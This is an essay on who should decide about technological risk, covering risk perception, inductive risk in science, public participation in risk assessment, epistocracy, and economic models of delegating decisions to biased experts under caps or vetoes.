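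The students and League members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 hazards, but when the researchers asked how many deaths each caused in an average year, they gave nuclear power the lowest figure. They ranked it first because of other concerns, including how many people might die in a single disastrous year. The experts' rankings largely followed yearly deaths.

In later studies, Slovic and his colleagues found that people judged a risk to be greater when it inspired dread, when those exposed had not chosen it or could not control it, and when one group bore the danger while another got the benefits. Expected harm leaves out these factors, although some of them, such as whether people chose the danger, are plainly relevant to whether a risk is acceptable. HSE's special limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people also takes account of more than expected harm.

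Dread is a more doubtful case. Living in fear of an explosion harms people even if the plant never explodes. But if a family is afraid because they think the danger is a hundred times greater than it is, telling them the actual risk may help more than building a thicker wall.

People can also misjudge how bad an outcome would be for them. In 1978, David Sackett and George Torrance found that patients on kidney dialysis rated life on dialysis more highly than members of the public did. Both experts and the people who face a risk may therefore overestimate how much a disabling injury would spoil a person's life if they have never been disabled themselves, so it is better to ask people who already live with the injury.

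### Values or blunders?

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein proposed that experts who are insulated from politics should regulate risk by weighing costs and benefits. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied that he had misunderstood why people disagree. They argued that people tend to judge dangers in ways that fit their idea of a good society, and called this tendency cultural cognition. Someone who admires free enterprise, for example, is likely to think that factories are safe. This would explain why members of the public disagree with each other, and not just with experts, about guns, nuclear power and climate change. If people's fears do express their values, an official who overrides those fears is also overriding their values.

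Sunstein answered that cultural cognition was mostly another result of limited reasoning. He wrote that officials should not neglect people's values, but that "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". Kahan and Slovic (2006) responded in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that worldviews also influence experts' assessments, and that a commitment to democracy forbids officials from simply dismissing popular fears as faulty reasoning.

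Part of this dispute can be tested. If people disagree about risk because they rely on quick impressions, those who think most carefully should disagree least. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues gave people the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse, while among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream's users did worse, since 75 per cent of them improved, compared with 84 per cent of the others. Many people notice the 223 and conclude that the cream works. Fewer than half of the participants got the answer right, and those who were good with numbers did best.

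The researchers then presented similar results as the effect of gun control on crime. Numerate liberals did very well when the correct answer was that gun control reduced crime, as did numerate conservatives when it was that gun control increased crime. When the correct answer went against their politics, being good with numbers helped little or not at all. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Kahan's own account of the ten years after the exchange, reports the same pattern in surveys, where the people most inclined to careful reasoning were the most divided on climate change, fracking and concealed handguns.

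That counts against Sunstein's belief that such disputes come from too little thought. It doesn't show that the beliefs in question are values, since a conservative whose politics lead him to misread the gun figures has still made a factual mistake. Christiansen and Hallsson (2017), in *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*, weigh both theories and think cultural cognition covers an important group of exceptions. Where a risk has not become tied to political identity, as with artificial sweeteners or radiation from mobile phones, people who know more science agree with experts more often, as Sunstein would expect. Christiansen and Hallsson also reject most of the case for treating factual beliefs about risk like values.

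Kahan's findings are worrying for anyone who wants a town to estimate its own risks. Once opinions about a plant become a test of party loyalty, education may only make residents better at defending what their side already believes. But most people who answer survey questions about fracking will never live near a well. Someone who does has a stronger reason to get the facts right, unless her job depends on the answer.

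### What is safety worth?

A resident who demands a thicker wall may have the odds wrong, or she may know the odds and mind the risk more than the regulator does. Christiansen and Hallsson point out that an official can't tell which from her demand alone. They think a democracy should follow the preferences people would have if their factual beliefs were true, and that the hard part is finding out what those preferences are.

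Sunstein recommends cost-benefit analysis, in which scientists estimate the odds of harm and the public puts a price on the risk, through surveys and the extra wages that people accept for dangerous work. Christiansen and Hallsson reply that the biases that distort people's estimates of risk probably distort these prices too. Some people also refuse to name a price, or name an absurd one, because they object to pricing such things at all. Analysts usually discard these answers, so the result doesn't reflect the view that no sum could justify the danger.

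Experts have an advantage in comparing one use of money with another. An analyst who has studied 587 measures knows what the same sum would achieve elsewhere, which a town arguing about one hazard has no reason to know. But the analyst can tell the town this. Suppose the people near the New Hampshire swamp could have chosen between burning the soil and spending the $9.3 million on medical care. At the median cost Tengs found, the medical care would have bought about 490 years of life. They might still have preferred clean soil, perhaps because they hoped to drain the swamp and build houses there. But if a company has to pay for the cleanup and the residents gain nothing from a cheaper one, they have little reason to accept it, however well they understand the risk.

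## Can experts supply the facts and leave the values to the public?

If engineers are better at estimating the chance of an explosion, and residents know better what they would give up to avoid one, an obvious compromise is for scientists to estimate the risk and for the public or its elected representatives to decide whether to accept it.

The best-known version of this compromise comes from the United States. By the early 1980s, federal agencies had been through bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Some critics suspected officials of adjusting the science to suit decisions they already wanted to make, and proposed moving risk assessment to a separate organisation. Congress ordered a study of the idea, and a National Research Council committee produced the National Academy of Sciences' *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book.

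The committee divided risk assessment into four steps. For a chemical, assessors ask whether it causes a disease, how the chance of disease changes with the dose, how much of the chemical people take in, and finally how much harm to expect. Officials then use this estimate in risk management. The committee told agencies to keep assessment and management clearly distinct, and the EPA built the Red Book's principles into its practice.

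But the committee opposed a separate organisation, because assessors and officials need to talk to each other. It also admitted that assessors make policy choices whenever the evidence is insufficient. It recommended uniform written guidelines so that assessors would not make these choices afresh for each chemical. The public could review the finished assessments, but an independent scientific board would draft the guidelines.

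### How strong must the evidence be?

Thirty years earlier, the American philosopher Richard Rudner had argued that scientists can't keep values out of their work. His argument, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), is roughly this:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
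3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to make a mistake.
4. So making value judgments is part of a scientist's job.

A chemist should be very sure before announcing that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison, while an inspector can be less sure before passing a batch of belt buckles. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, together with the harm the error would do.

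Some simple algebra shows how strong the evidence must be. Suppose scientists have to report whether a chemical in a town's water is safe. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, such as an expensive filter that nobody needed, and let *M* be the cost of a miss, such as years of illness. If the probability that the chemical is harmful is *p*, reporting "unsafe" has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and reporting "safe" has an expected cost of *pM*. "Unsafe" is the better report when

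*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If the two errors are equally costly, the threshold is 50 per cent. As a miss becomes more costly, the threshold falls. (The rule compares average costs, so someone especially anxious to avoid the worst outcome would want a lower threshold still.)

Suppose two scientists study the water and both find a 5 per cent probability that the chemical is harmful. They agree that a false alarm would cost $10 million but disagree about the cost of a miss.

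| | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Expected cost of reporting "unsafe" | Expected cost of reporting "safe" | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scientist | $990 million | 1 per cent | $9.5 million | $49.5 million | "Unsafe" |
| Second scientist | $90 million | 10 per cent | $9.5 million | $4.5 million | "Safe" |

A resident who sees only the reports will think the scientists disagree about the water, although they disagree only about how bad the illness would be. If the town follows the second scientist, it also accepts his judgment of how much its residents' health matters, probably without knowing he made one.

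The philosopher Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000, using research on dioxin, a toxic by-product of burning waste. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) summarise her example in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* Toxicologists who give dioxin to rats must choose how large a difference in cancer rates to count as a real effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms, which cost industry money, but misses more real dangers, which damages public health. Douglas concludes that toxicologists should choose the standard by weighing these harms according to their own moral and social values.

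Even if Douglas is right, this doesn't help the people at risk, because a toxicologist who lives far from the waste incinerator may consider missing a real hazard much less serious than its neighbours would.

### Reporting the probability instead

The two scientists could simply have told the town that the probability was 5 per cent. Jeffrey (1956) proposed this as an answer to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. No single verdict on the batch can suit them both, because a mistake would be much worse for the child.

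Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of live virus in a dose is 0.1 per cent and throwing away a good dose wastes $10. If infecting the child would do $1 million of harm, the doctor's threshold is about 0.001 per cent, so she should throw the dose away. If infecting the monkey would do $1,000 of harm, the vet's threshold is about 1 per cent, so he should use it. A scientist who gives both of them the probability lets each make the right choice. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all.

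Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 per cent, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that she need not accept this hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities.

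The German philosopher Gregor Betz offers a more practical defence by arguing that scientists can qualify their findings until hardly any doubt remains. They might report that the probability of harm from the water is between 2 and 8 per cent, or 5 per cent if a particular model is correct, instead of calling the water unsafe. A cautious enough statement is so unlikely to be wrong that scientists can decide whether to make it without weighing the consequences of an error. Betz also thinks that science must stay free of social values to be politically legitimate, since voters can't remove a scientist whose values they dislike, as they can a minister.

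A range of 2 to 8 per cent would be enough for the town to decide. If a miss would cost $990 million, the town should buy the filter, because the whole range is above the threshold of 1 per cent. If a miss would cost $90 million, it shouldn't, because the whole range is below the threshold of 10 per cent. But a range of 0.5 to 20 per cent includes both thresholds, so in either case the town couldn't decide without knowing which part of the range to believe.

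### Choices that come before the probability

Every range also depends on earlier decisions about which data to use, which harms to count and which model to apply. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the first chapter of the Red Book, lists 25 points at which assessors may have to make a judgment when deciding whether a chemical causes cancer, and 13 more when they work out how the risk varies with the dose. For example, they must decide whether to count benign tumours, only some of which become malignant, and whether to use results from all the animals tested or only from the most sensitive strain.

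The choice of model can matter even more. The largest animal experiment at the time used 24,000 animals, but it was designed only to find the dose that increased tumours by 1 per cent. Regulators care about risks as low as one in 100,000, so they have to extend the dose-response curve far below any tested dose. Several curves may fit the tested doses reasonably well but diverge at lower doses. For one chemical, a nitrosamine, three models put the dose that would cause cancer in one rat in a million at 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion.

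Suppose people respond as rats do, and a town's water contains one part per billion of this chemical. Under the first model, where risk is almost proportional to dose at these levels, about 33 people in a million will get cancer from it. Under the third model, fewer than one in a million will. A town whose limit was ten in a million would have to treat its water if the first model was right, but not if the third was. Assessors also have to convert animal doses into human ones, and their choice of method can change the estimated risk by a factor of up to 35.

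The same problem arises with explosions. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, Hansson (2005) considers an accident that happens only if two safety valves both fail, when each has a one in 500 chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 250,000. But a careless maintenance crew might damage both valves, and if the valves always failed together, the chance would be one in 500. Engineers can rarely identify every such connection, so they have to decide how much to allow for those they haven't found.

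Betz could reply that assessors should report the result under each assumption. But even if only ten of the 38 judgments were open, with two options each, there would be 1,024 possible assessments, and somebody would have to choose which ones to show the town. Scientists also don't notice every choice they make. Douglas points out that pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times and disagreed about how many tumours they contained. These disagreements arose before any statistical analysis, and a report that gave only a tumour count would hide them.

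Uygun Tunç and Tunç defend the older ideal of keeping social values out of science. They argue that scientists use a statistical test only to decide whether to accept a piece of evidence, such as a higher rate of tumours in one group of rats. Scientists accept a broader claim after using several methods and ruling out other explanations. If the experiments are too small to show which model is right, choosing one by its social consequences ends the argument without answering the question. They add that evidence can eventually bring scientists to agree, whereas people may never agree about social values.

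This is a good reason for researchers to wait for better evidence before deciding what to put in textbooks. It is less helpful to a regulator, because people keep drinking the water while she waits. For very low doses, the National Academies committee thought an experiment large enough to distinguish between the models was probably impossible in practice.

Assessors therefore need some values to produce an estimate at all, but they need not use their own. The town could supply them.

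### Giving the public a voice in the assessment

The American philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette calls her position scientific proceduralism. In *How Some Risk Frameworks Disenfranchise the Public* (1997), she places herself between people who think estimating a risk involves no values and people who treat risk as a social construct. She thinks some estimates are better than others, but that scientists have no special right to decide how to act when they don't know the answer.

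In *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts*, Shrader-Frechette (1995) proposes two ways for the public to take part. Citizens and agencies could agree in advance on default options for assessors to use whenever the evidence was unclear, which might include assuming that a chemical has no safe dose unless someone shows otherwise. People could also negotiate rules for a particular site. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the government wanted to bury nuclear waste, some assessors used a model that treated the rock as porous, although it was heavily fractured and water could move through it faster than the model predicted. Scientists would explain the model, and Nevadans would help decide when its use was acceptable, without making the scientific judgments themselves.

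Her account of Yucca Mountain also shows how much the wording of a question can affect the answer. In 1992, the Department of Energy allowed its assessors only two answers, suitable or unsuitable, and told them to call the site suitable unless they could prove otherwise. Reviewers warned that nobody could properly quantify the danger from future earthquakes and volcanoes. Under the department's rule, this ignorance counted in favour of the site, and residents don't need training in geology to object to that.

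Shrader-Frechette's proposal would be demanding for citizens, who would have to follow technical arguments closely enough to understand the effect of each default option. It could also lead to more caution than anyone intended. Suppose the public chooses default options that make assessors report ten times the most likely risk. If a town then adds its own tenfold margin without knowing this, it ends up with a hundredfold margin. Assessors could prevent this by also reporting the most likely figure.

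A more basic difficulty is deciding which citizens should choose. Shrader-Frechette thinks that assessors should generally try harder to avoid misses than false alarms, but a town that badly needs jobs might prefer the opposite. In 1997 she wrote that "those who bear the burdens have the right to accept or reject the load", which is close to the strong form of the claim. A national default option can't give each town that right, because the people near one site would have to live with a rule that everyone else helped to choose.

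### Imagined and actual discussions

The philosopher Philip Kitcher would judge such choices by an imagined discussion. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) and *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), he asks what people representing every point of view would agree to if they understood the relevant science and took one another's needs seriously. By this test, a standard of evidence for the town's water is acceptable if these people would endorse it.

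The discussion need not take place, so real citizens have to do almost nothing. It also corrects for ignorance and selfishness, which a town meeting may not do. But somebody has to guess how the discussion would end, and the people at risk can't easily show that the guess is wrong. An official could tell a family with small children that they would have accepted the looser standard if they had been better informed. Kitcher recognises that real institutions are needed too, and suggests that scientists teach small groups of citizens about their work so that those citizens can advise everyone else.

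Thirteen years after the Red Book, another National Research Council committee recommended an "analytic-deliberative" approach in *Understanding Risk* (1996). Scientists still do the analysis, but they discuss the risk with the people affected from the beginning, when everyone can still influence which questions the scientists study.

The committee's main complaint was that agencies often did thorough analyses of the wrong question. The EPA had spent $6 million on a 2,000-page reassessment of dioxin, drawing on about $1 billion of research. Scientists still disagreed about the danger, and agreement might not have helped officials much. An official deciding whether to allow an incinerator has to consider many chemicals besides dioxin and many illnesses besides cancer. People living nearby may also ask why their town, which already has several toxic sites, should get another.

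In East Liverpool, Ohio, officials arranged trial burns at a new waste incinerator to reduce uncertainty about its risks, but the controversy got worse. Some neighbours feared that by the time the results came in, the company would have spent so much that the government could no longer refuse permission. More accurate measurements could not have resolved that objection, but asking the neighbours before construction might have.

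The National Academies committee did not want a public meeting about every decision. People generally trust regulators with airline safety, for example, and routine permits need little discussion. Disputed hazards, however, would take a great deal of citizens' time, and some citizens would need travel money or help from their own experts. The committee admitted that the process could be slow and expensive, and that anyone who gained from delay could exploit it. It also found little systematic knowledge about what works. Many of its own examples had not been carefully evaluated, and there was no clear definition of success.

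This approach also gives residents limited power. They help choose the questions and interpret the answers, but the agency can still make the final decision. Even if the neighbours in East Liverpool had persuaded officials to study every danger they cared about, the officials could still have approved the incinerator.

### One standard for textbooks, another for taps

Hansson's solution, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to use separate standards of proof for science and policy. Scientists should demand strong evidence before adding a claim to accepted knowledge, roughly what a detailed textbook could state without reservation, because later research would otherwise rest on mistakes. Policymakers usually rely on that knowledge, but they may also act on evidence that is too weak for the textbook. For example, if a mechanic suspects a serious defect in an aircraft engine, the airline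 should delay the flight without waiting for proof.

With this distinction, the two scientists who studied the town's water could sign the same report, stating that nobody has shown the chemical to be harmful but that there is a 5 per cent chance that it is. The town would then choose its own values for *F* and *M*. Rudner's argument no longer gives the scientists a reason to decide how much the residents' health matters, at least once they have reached the 5 per cent figure.

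Citizens would have to accept many precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. If 20 towns each faced an independent 5 per cent chance of harm and all bought filters, on average 19 filters would be wasted. At $10 million each, those false alarms would cost $190 million, much less than one miss at $990 million. But residents of the 19 towns might see only expensive mistakes and take the next warning less seriously.

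Residents also have to consider that the experts may be wrong. Hansson imagines experts who estimate a one in 100 million chance that a new medical microbe will become dangerous. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that their analysis contains a basic error, and the true risk in that case is one in 1,000, the possibility of error alone adds a risk of one in a million, which is 100 times the official estimate. A resident who worries about the microbe may understand the official figure but not fully trust it.

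Separate standards don't remove the choices made in estimating the probability. An official who acts directly on the nitrosamine results still has to choose one of the three models, and she can't work out which is right from the town's values for *F* and *M*. But residents can use those values to see which scientific disagreements matter to the decision. If the town's threshold is 1 per cent and every plausible model gives a probability of harm between 3 and 8 per cent, they can buy the filter without discussing the models. If one model gives 0.5 per cent, they should ask why anyone believes it and whether they are willing to rely on it. They would still need people who understand the chemistry to tell them which models are plausible.

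## When may those who know more have the last word?

If residents need chemists to tell them which models are plausible, they may wonder why the chemists shouldn't make the whole decision. Plato made a similar argument about government in the *Republic*, where he concluded that philosophers should rule. He compares a democratic city to a ship whose owner is big and strong but short-sighted, slightly deaf and ignorant of navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, although none of them has learned to steer. They call the one man who has studied the stars and the winds a useless stargazer.

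An epistocracy is a political system that gives more power to those who know more. Technocracy, in which experts decide because of their expertise, is one version. John Stuart Mill proposed a milder version in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), with one vote for most adults and several for educated people. In a pamphlet two years earlier, he had suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a doctor or lawyer. Under that scheme, a surgeon living well out of range of a chemical plant might have six votes on its safety, while an unskilled labourer living beside it would have one. Mill acknowledged that in giving the wiser of two people more weight, "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is."

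### A right to competent voters

A more recent argument for epistocracy begins with the same worry about risk that leads other people to favour the neighbours. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, imagines a jury that ignores the trial and convicts the defendant anyway. He also imagines a doctor who prescribes whatever drug a witch doctor finds spelled out in alphabet soup. The verdict and the prescription might happen to be right, but the jury and the doctor have still exposed someone to undue risk. From there the argument goes roughly as follows:

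1. When a government will impose a high-stakes decision by force, competent people should make it in a competent way.
2. Voters make such decisions, because the rulers they choose can start wars and cause depressions.
3. Many voters are ignorant, irrational or prejudiced.
4. So people who can't show that they are competent should not vote.

Brennan suggests an exam, like a driving test, which one American state could try first. He admits that a party in power might rig it, and that nobody knows whether it would lead to better government.

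The comparison with juries is weak when the voters also bear the risk. A careless juror sends someone else to prison, but if the five households beside the plant choose a limit carelessly, they endanger themselves. They also endanger each other, because they share a containment wall, so Brennan's principle still has some force. But it is a much better argument against letting distant voters decide when they know nothing about the plant and would be unharmed if it exploded.

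Brennan argues that voters are ignorant partly because one vote matters so little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a common estimate that a single vote has a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. In a vote between two limits, each of the five households would have a 38 per cent chance of casting the deciding vote if the other four were equally likely to vote either way. Among 5,000 neighbours with the same odds, the chance would still be about 1 per cent. Brennan cites evidence that people become better informed, though also more selfish, when their votes count for more.

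An exam could also exclude people for the wrong reason. If it tested whether people understand probability, and only the Davises and the Evanses passed, the limit would rise from 10 deaths per million people a year to somewhere between 50 and 100. But the Allens are cautious because they have so much to lose, and learning more about probability might not change their minds.

### "What makes you boss?"

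In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the American philosopher David Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people know more of them than others. He denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule, and calls the belief that it does the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. In a 2006 debate on the website Cato Unbound, Estlund argued that if being right were enough and Catholicism were true, Catholics would be entitled to rule everyone else.

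Estlund holds that nobody may rule without a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view. Objections from crazy or vicious people don't count. Reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. They may also suspect that the people who pass a test of knowledge share a hidden bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good. That suspicion would be easy to understand at a chemical plant, because the people who know most about the plant probably work there.

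Brennan replies that he claimed only that incompetent people shouldn't be bosses, not that experts should be. He compares his exam to the voting age. Some 17-year-olds would vote more wisely than many adults, and reasonable people disagree about where to set the age, yet few consider the age limit a terrible injustice. But a 17-year-old only has to wait a year. Brennan thinks almost anyone could pass the exam with enough effort, but a neighbour who kept failing would have to live with the plant's danger without ever having a vote on it.

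Estlund does care whether decisions are good. Drawing a limit out of a hat would be fair to the five households, but none of them would want it chosen that way. He thinks people should obey a decision they disagree with if it came from a procedure that all reasonable people could accept and that does better than chance. His model is a properly run jury trial, because its verdict binds people even when it is wrong.

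The economist Bryan Caplan objected that a majority bosses people around just as much as a panel of experts would. Estlund agreed, and wrote in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that bosses can sometimes be legitimate. His argument therefore allows the households to let an engineer set their limit. Her knowledge of explosions doesn't give her that authority by itself, but their vote to appoint her would, which fits the weak form of the claim that risk bearers should decide.

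### Citizens choose the aims and experts choose the means

The American philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015) that citizens should choose society's aims and decide how to trade them off when they conflict, while experts and officials work out how to achieve them. Citizens then remain "in the driver's seat" without having to become economists or engineers. Christiano allows that some people may be wiser than others about values, but he thinks modern societies have no public standard for identifying them.

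The five households might therefore choose a limit of 10 and let engineers decide whether to meet it with a thicker wall or a smaller tank. But the households can't choose sensibly between 5 and 10 until someone tells them how much the stricter limit would add to their heating bills. Brennan argues in *Values-Only Voting?* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017) that people need to know a lot about costs before they can choose aims at all.

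The experts who supply this information can also influence the choice. Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, points out that people often choose differently when the same options are described in different words. For example, a risk of one in 100,000 a year is about one in 1,400 over 70 years. A household might accept the risk when given the yearly figure but refuse it when given the lifetime one, so an engineer should give both.

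Brennan's main objection is that citizens can't tell whether the experts have done what they asked. A yacht owner who tells his captain to sail to Bermuda can at least see that he hasn't arrived in Haiti. But suppose voters elect a party to reduce unemployment, and unemployment doubles. The party may have failed, or it may have prevented something even worse, and voters would need to know a lot of economics to tell which.

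A limit on the risk of an explosion is even harder to check. If the chance of an explosion is 10 in a million a year, the chance of getting through 20 years without one is 99.98 per cent. If an explosion is ten times more likely than that, the chance of avoiding one for 20 years is still 99.8 per cent. So the households could live beside a plant that broke their limit for 20 years without noticing.

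Christiano once thought that a society was democratic as long as its experts pursued the citizens' aims, whether or not the citizens knew it. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, persuaded him that citizens also need good reason to believe that experts are doing so. He thinks competition among experts can provide that reason. If a political party relies on bad science, rival parties and other scientists have a reason to expose it, and journalists can explain the problem to everyone else. Neighbours of a chemical plant would have this protection only if independent engineers could inspect the plant and see the company's data.

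### Having the right to decide without having control

Even people with final authority may have little control over what is decided. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board often approves whatever the executives propose. Someone who knows little about the options is usually wise to accept a better-informed subordinate's recommendation, as long as the two have similar enough aims.

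Suppose a residents' committee has the final say on 100 safety projects a year but has time to study only 10. An inspector works out the best option, from his own point of view, for 80 per cent of the projects. The committee makes its own choice on the 10 it studies. The inspector has recommendations for, on average, 72 of the other 90, and the committee approves them all. Nothing happens on the remaining 18. The inspector therefore has real authority over 72 projects, even though the committee has formal authority over all 100.

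Aghion and Tirole also explain why the committee might give up its formal authority. Suppose a project is worth 1 to the residents if it is their favourite option, and 0.6 on average if it is the inspector's. If the committee keeps the final say, the residents get 10 + 72 × 0.6, or about 53. If it handed over the decisions and nobody worked any harder, they would get only 50, because the inspector would choose his own favourite whenever he was informed. But an inspector who knows that nobody will overrule him has more reason to investigate. If he worked out the best option for 95 per cent of the projects, the residents would get about 57.

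The people who bear a risk could keep the final say on only the few projects that matter most to them and hire someone to help study those. A committee with too many decisions or too little time will end up approving most of what its adviser recommends, whether the adviser is an inspector or a machine.

### A limit with discretion beneath it

Economists use a standard model to work out how much freedom to give an expert whose aims differ from the public's. It builds on work by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed in 1982 how a conflict of interest makes advice less informative.

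Suppose a regulator must decide how much risk to permit at a plant, on a scale from 0 (no risk) to 1 (a yearly risk of 100 deaths per million people). The right level, *t*, is low if safety improvements are cheap and high if they are expensive. The public knows only that *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An official knows *t* exactly, but he meets the company every week and prefers a looser level, *t* + *b*. The public's loss is the square of the difference between the permitted level and *t*, so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

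If *b* = 0.1, the official always wants to permit 10 more deaths per million than he should. The public could ask him for *t* and decide for itself, but he would add 10 to the true figure if it believed him, and 20 if it learned to subtract 10. He therefore cannot credibly report an exact figure, only whether the right level is low or high.

The dividing line turns out to be 30. If he reports "low", the public's best guess is 15, the middle of the range from 0 to 30. If he reports "high", it is 65. When the right level is exactly 30, the official wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he has no reason to lie about which side of the line it is on. The public's expected loss is

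(0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 ≈ 0.031.

If the public lets the official decide, he always permits 10 too many, and the loss is 0.1² = 0.010. The public does better this way because his decision makes full use of his knowledge and his bias causes relatively little loss.

It can do better still by letting him choose any level up to a cap of 1 − *b*, which is 90 deaths per million. If the right level is 85, he would like to permit 95 but has to stop at 90, so he is wrong by 5 instead of 10. The cap sometimes makes him too strict, but never by more than 10. The expected loss is

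*b*²(1 − 2*b*) + 2*b*³/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3,

or about 0.0087 when *b* = 0.1.

| Who chooses the permitted level | Expected loss, *b* = 0.1 | Expected loss, *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The public, after taking advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| The official, with no cap | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| The official, under a cap of 1 − *b* | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

When *b* = 0.3, advice is useless. Even if the right level is 0, the official wants 30, which is closer to a guess of 50 than to 0, so he will always report "high". The public must ignore him and choose 50, which is still slightly better than letting him decide freely. The economist Wouter Dessein showed more generally in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that handing over the decision is better than taking advice unless the conflict of interest is large. In this example, advice becomes the better choice when *b* is above about 0.29. When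 *b* = 0.3, though, letting the official decide up to a cap of 70 deaths per million reduces the loss by about a third compared with taking advice.

Bengt Holmström introduced the idea of restricting an expert's options in this way, and Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek worked out when it is best to let the expert choose freely within a range in *Optimal Delegation* (2008). In this example, no other cap does better than 1 − *b*. The model therefore supports a public limit on risk, with experts free to choose below it. British safety law already combines an upper limit with some discretion below it, although HSE sets the limit rather than the neighbours.

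### Would a veto work as well?

The residents might prefer to let the official propose a level of risk while keeping a veto for themselves. Dessein found that a veto usually leaves the decision maker worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Marino (2007) disputes this in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*. Which arrangement is better depends largely on what happens after a veto.

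Suppose again that *b* = 0.1, and that a veto closes the plant, making the permitted level 0. If the right level is 5, the official would like to propose 15. The residents would infer that the right level was 5, and because they would rather have a limit that is 5 too strict than one that is 10 too loose, they would close the plant. The veto therefore gives the official a reason to exaggerate by proposing 25, as if the right level were 15.

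Now suppose a veto sets the level at 90. If the official proposes 70, the residents can work out that the right level is 60. They accept, because 70 is closer to 60 than 90 is. If he proposes 95, they work out that the right level is 85 and veto it, because 90 is closer. The result is the same as under the cap. Mylovanov (2004) proved more generally that a veto can achieve anything a more complicated rule could, as long as the public can choose in advance what happens if it uses the veto.

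In practice, the public often can't choose. Mylovanov cites the US Congress as an example of a body with a veto over proposals made by others. Under a 1996 law, Congress can cancel a new regulation, usually with the president's signature, but the old rule then normally comes back. If the old rule allows more pollution, people who think the new one is too weak gain nothing if Congress cancels it.

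### What the public has to know

To choose the best cap, the public has to know how biased the official is. If it sets the cap at 90 because it thinks *b* is 0.1, when *b* is really 0.3, its loss is about 0.063. If it makes the opposite mistake and sets the cap at 70, its loss is about 0.015. Even with either mistake, it does better than it would by taking advice and deciding for itself.

Getting the direction of the bias wrong is more serious. A cap does not restrain an official who is too cautious, as Breyer thought American regulators were, so the public would have to limit how strict the official could be. An agency's bias can also change. When the EPA stopped putting a money value on better health in January 2026, it gave itself a reason to favour looser air pollution limits.

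The cap must also apply to something the public can observe. If only the official can estimate the chance of an explosion, he can permit a risk of 110 and report 90. The residents could instead limit the amount of chlorine on the site, or set a minimum distance between it and the nearest house, and anyone allowed through the gate could check. The residents would need engineers to work out how many tonnes correspond to a risk of 90, but they could ask ones who don't work for the company or the regulator.

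The model also assumes that the expert knows *t* exactly, which real experts don't. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* explains that if the expert has to choose what to investigate, the public can do better by keeping the decision. An official who makes the decision himself will study whatever helps him get his own way, but one who has to persuade the residents may have a reason to study what matters to them.

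Finally, the model represents the public as one person with a single idea of the right level. The five households would first have to agree on a cap, and the model has no rule for whose votes count.

### Independent agencies

Governments often delegate decisions to agencies that ministers don't control from day to day, such as the Bank of England. The government sets a target for inflation, such as 2 per cent, and a committee at the Bank chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet the target. A separate statistics office publishes the inflation rate every month. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target, the governor must write a public letter explaining why. In extreme circumstances, the Treasury can take over the decision, subject to Parliament's approval.

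Inflation targeting is close to Christiano's division of labour, and it works partly because everyone can see the inflation rate. Nobody can publish a monthly measurement of the chance that a chemical plant will explode. A safety agency could publish how often valves fail and how much chlorine is on the site, but people can't judge the agency's work by the number of explosions until it is too late.

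Pettit (2004) observes in *Depoliticizing Democracy* that careful deliberation and democratic control often conflict. An independent agency can weigh the evidence more calmly than a parliament can in the week after an accident, but it may also ignore people who have good reason to be angry.

A power to reverse any decision the agency makes, which residents might therefore want, would undo the benefits of delegation. In the model, when the official permits 70, the residents can infer that the right level was 60, and they will be tempted to overrule him. If he expects that, he will permit 80 next time. Soon they will be unable to learn anything exact from his choices, and their expected loss will rise from 0.0087 to 0.031, the same as if he had only advised them.

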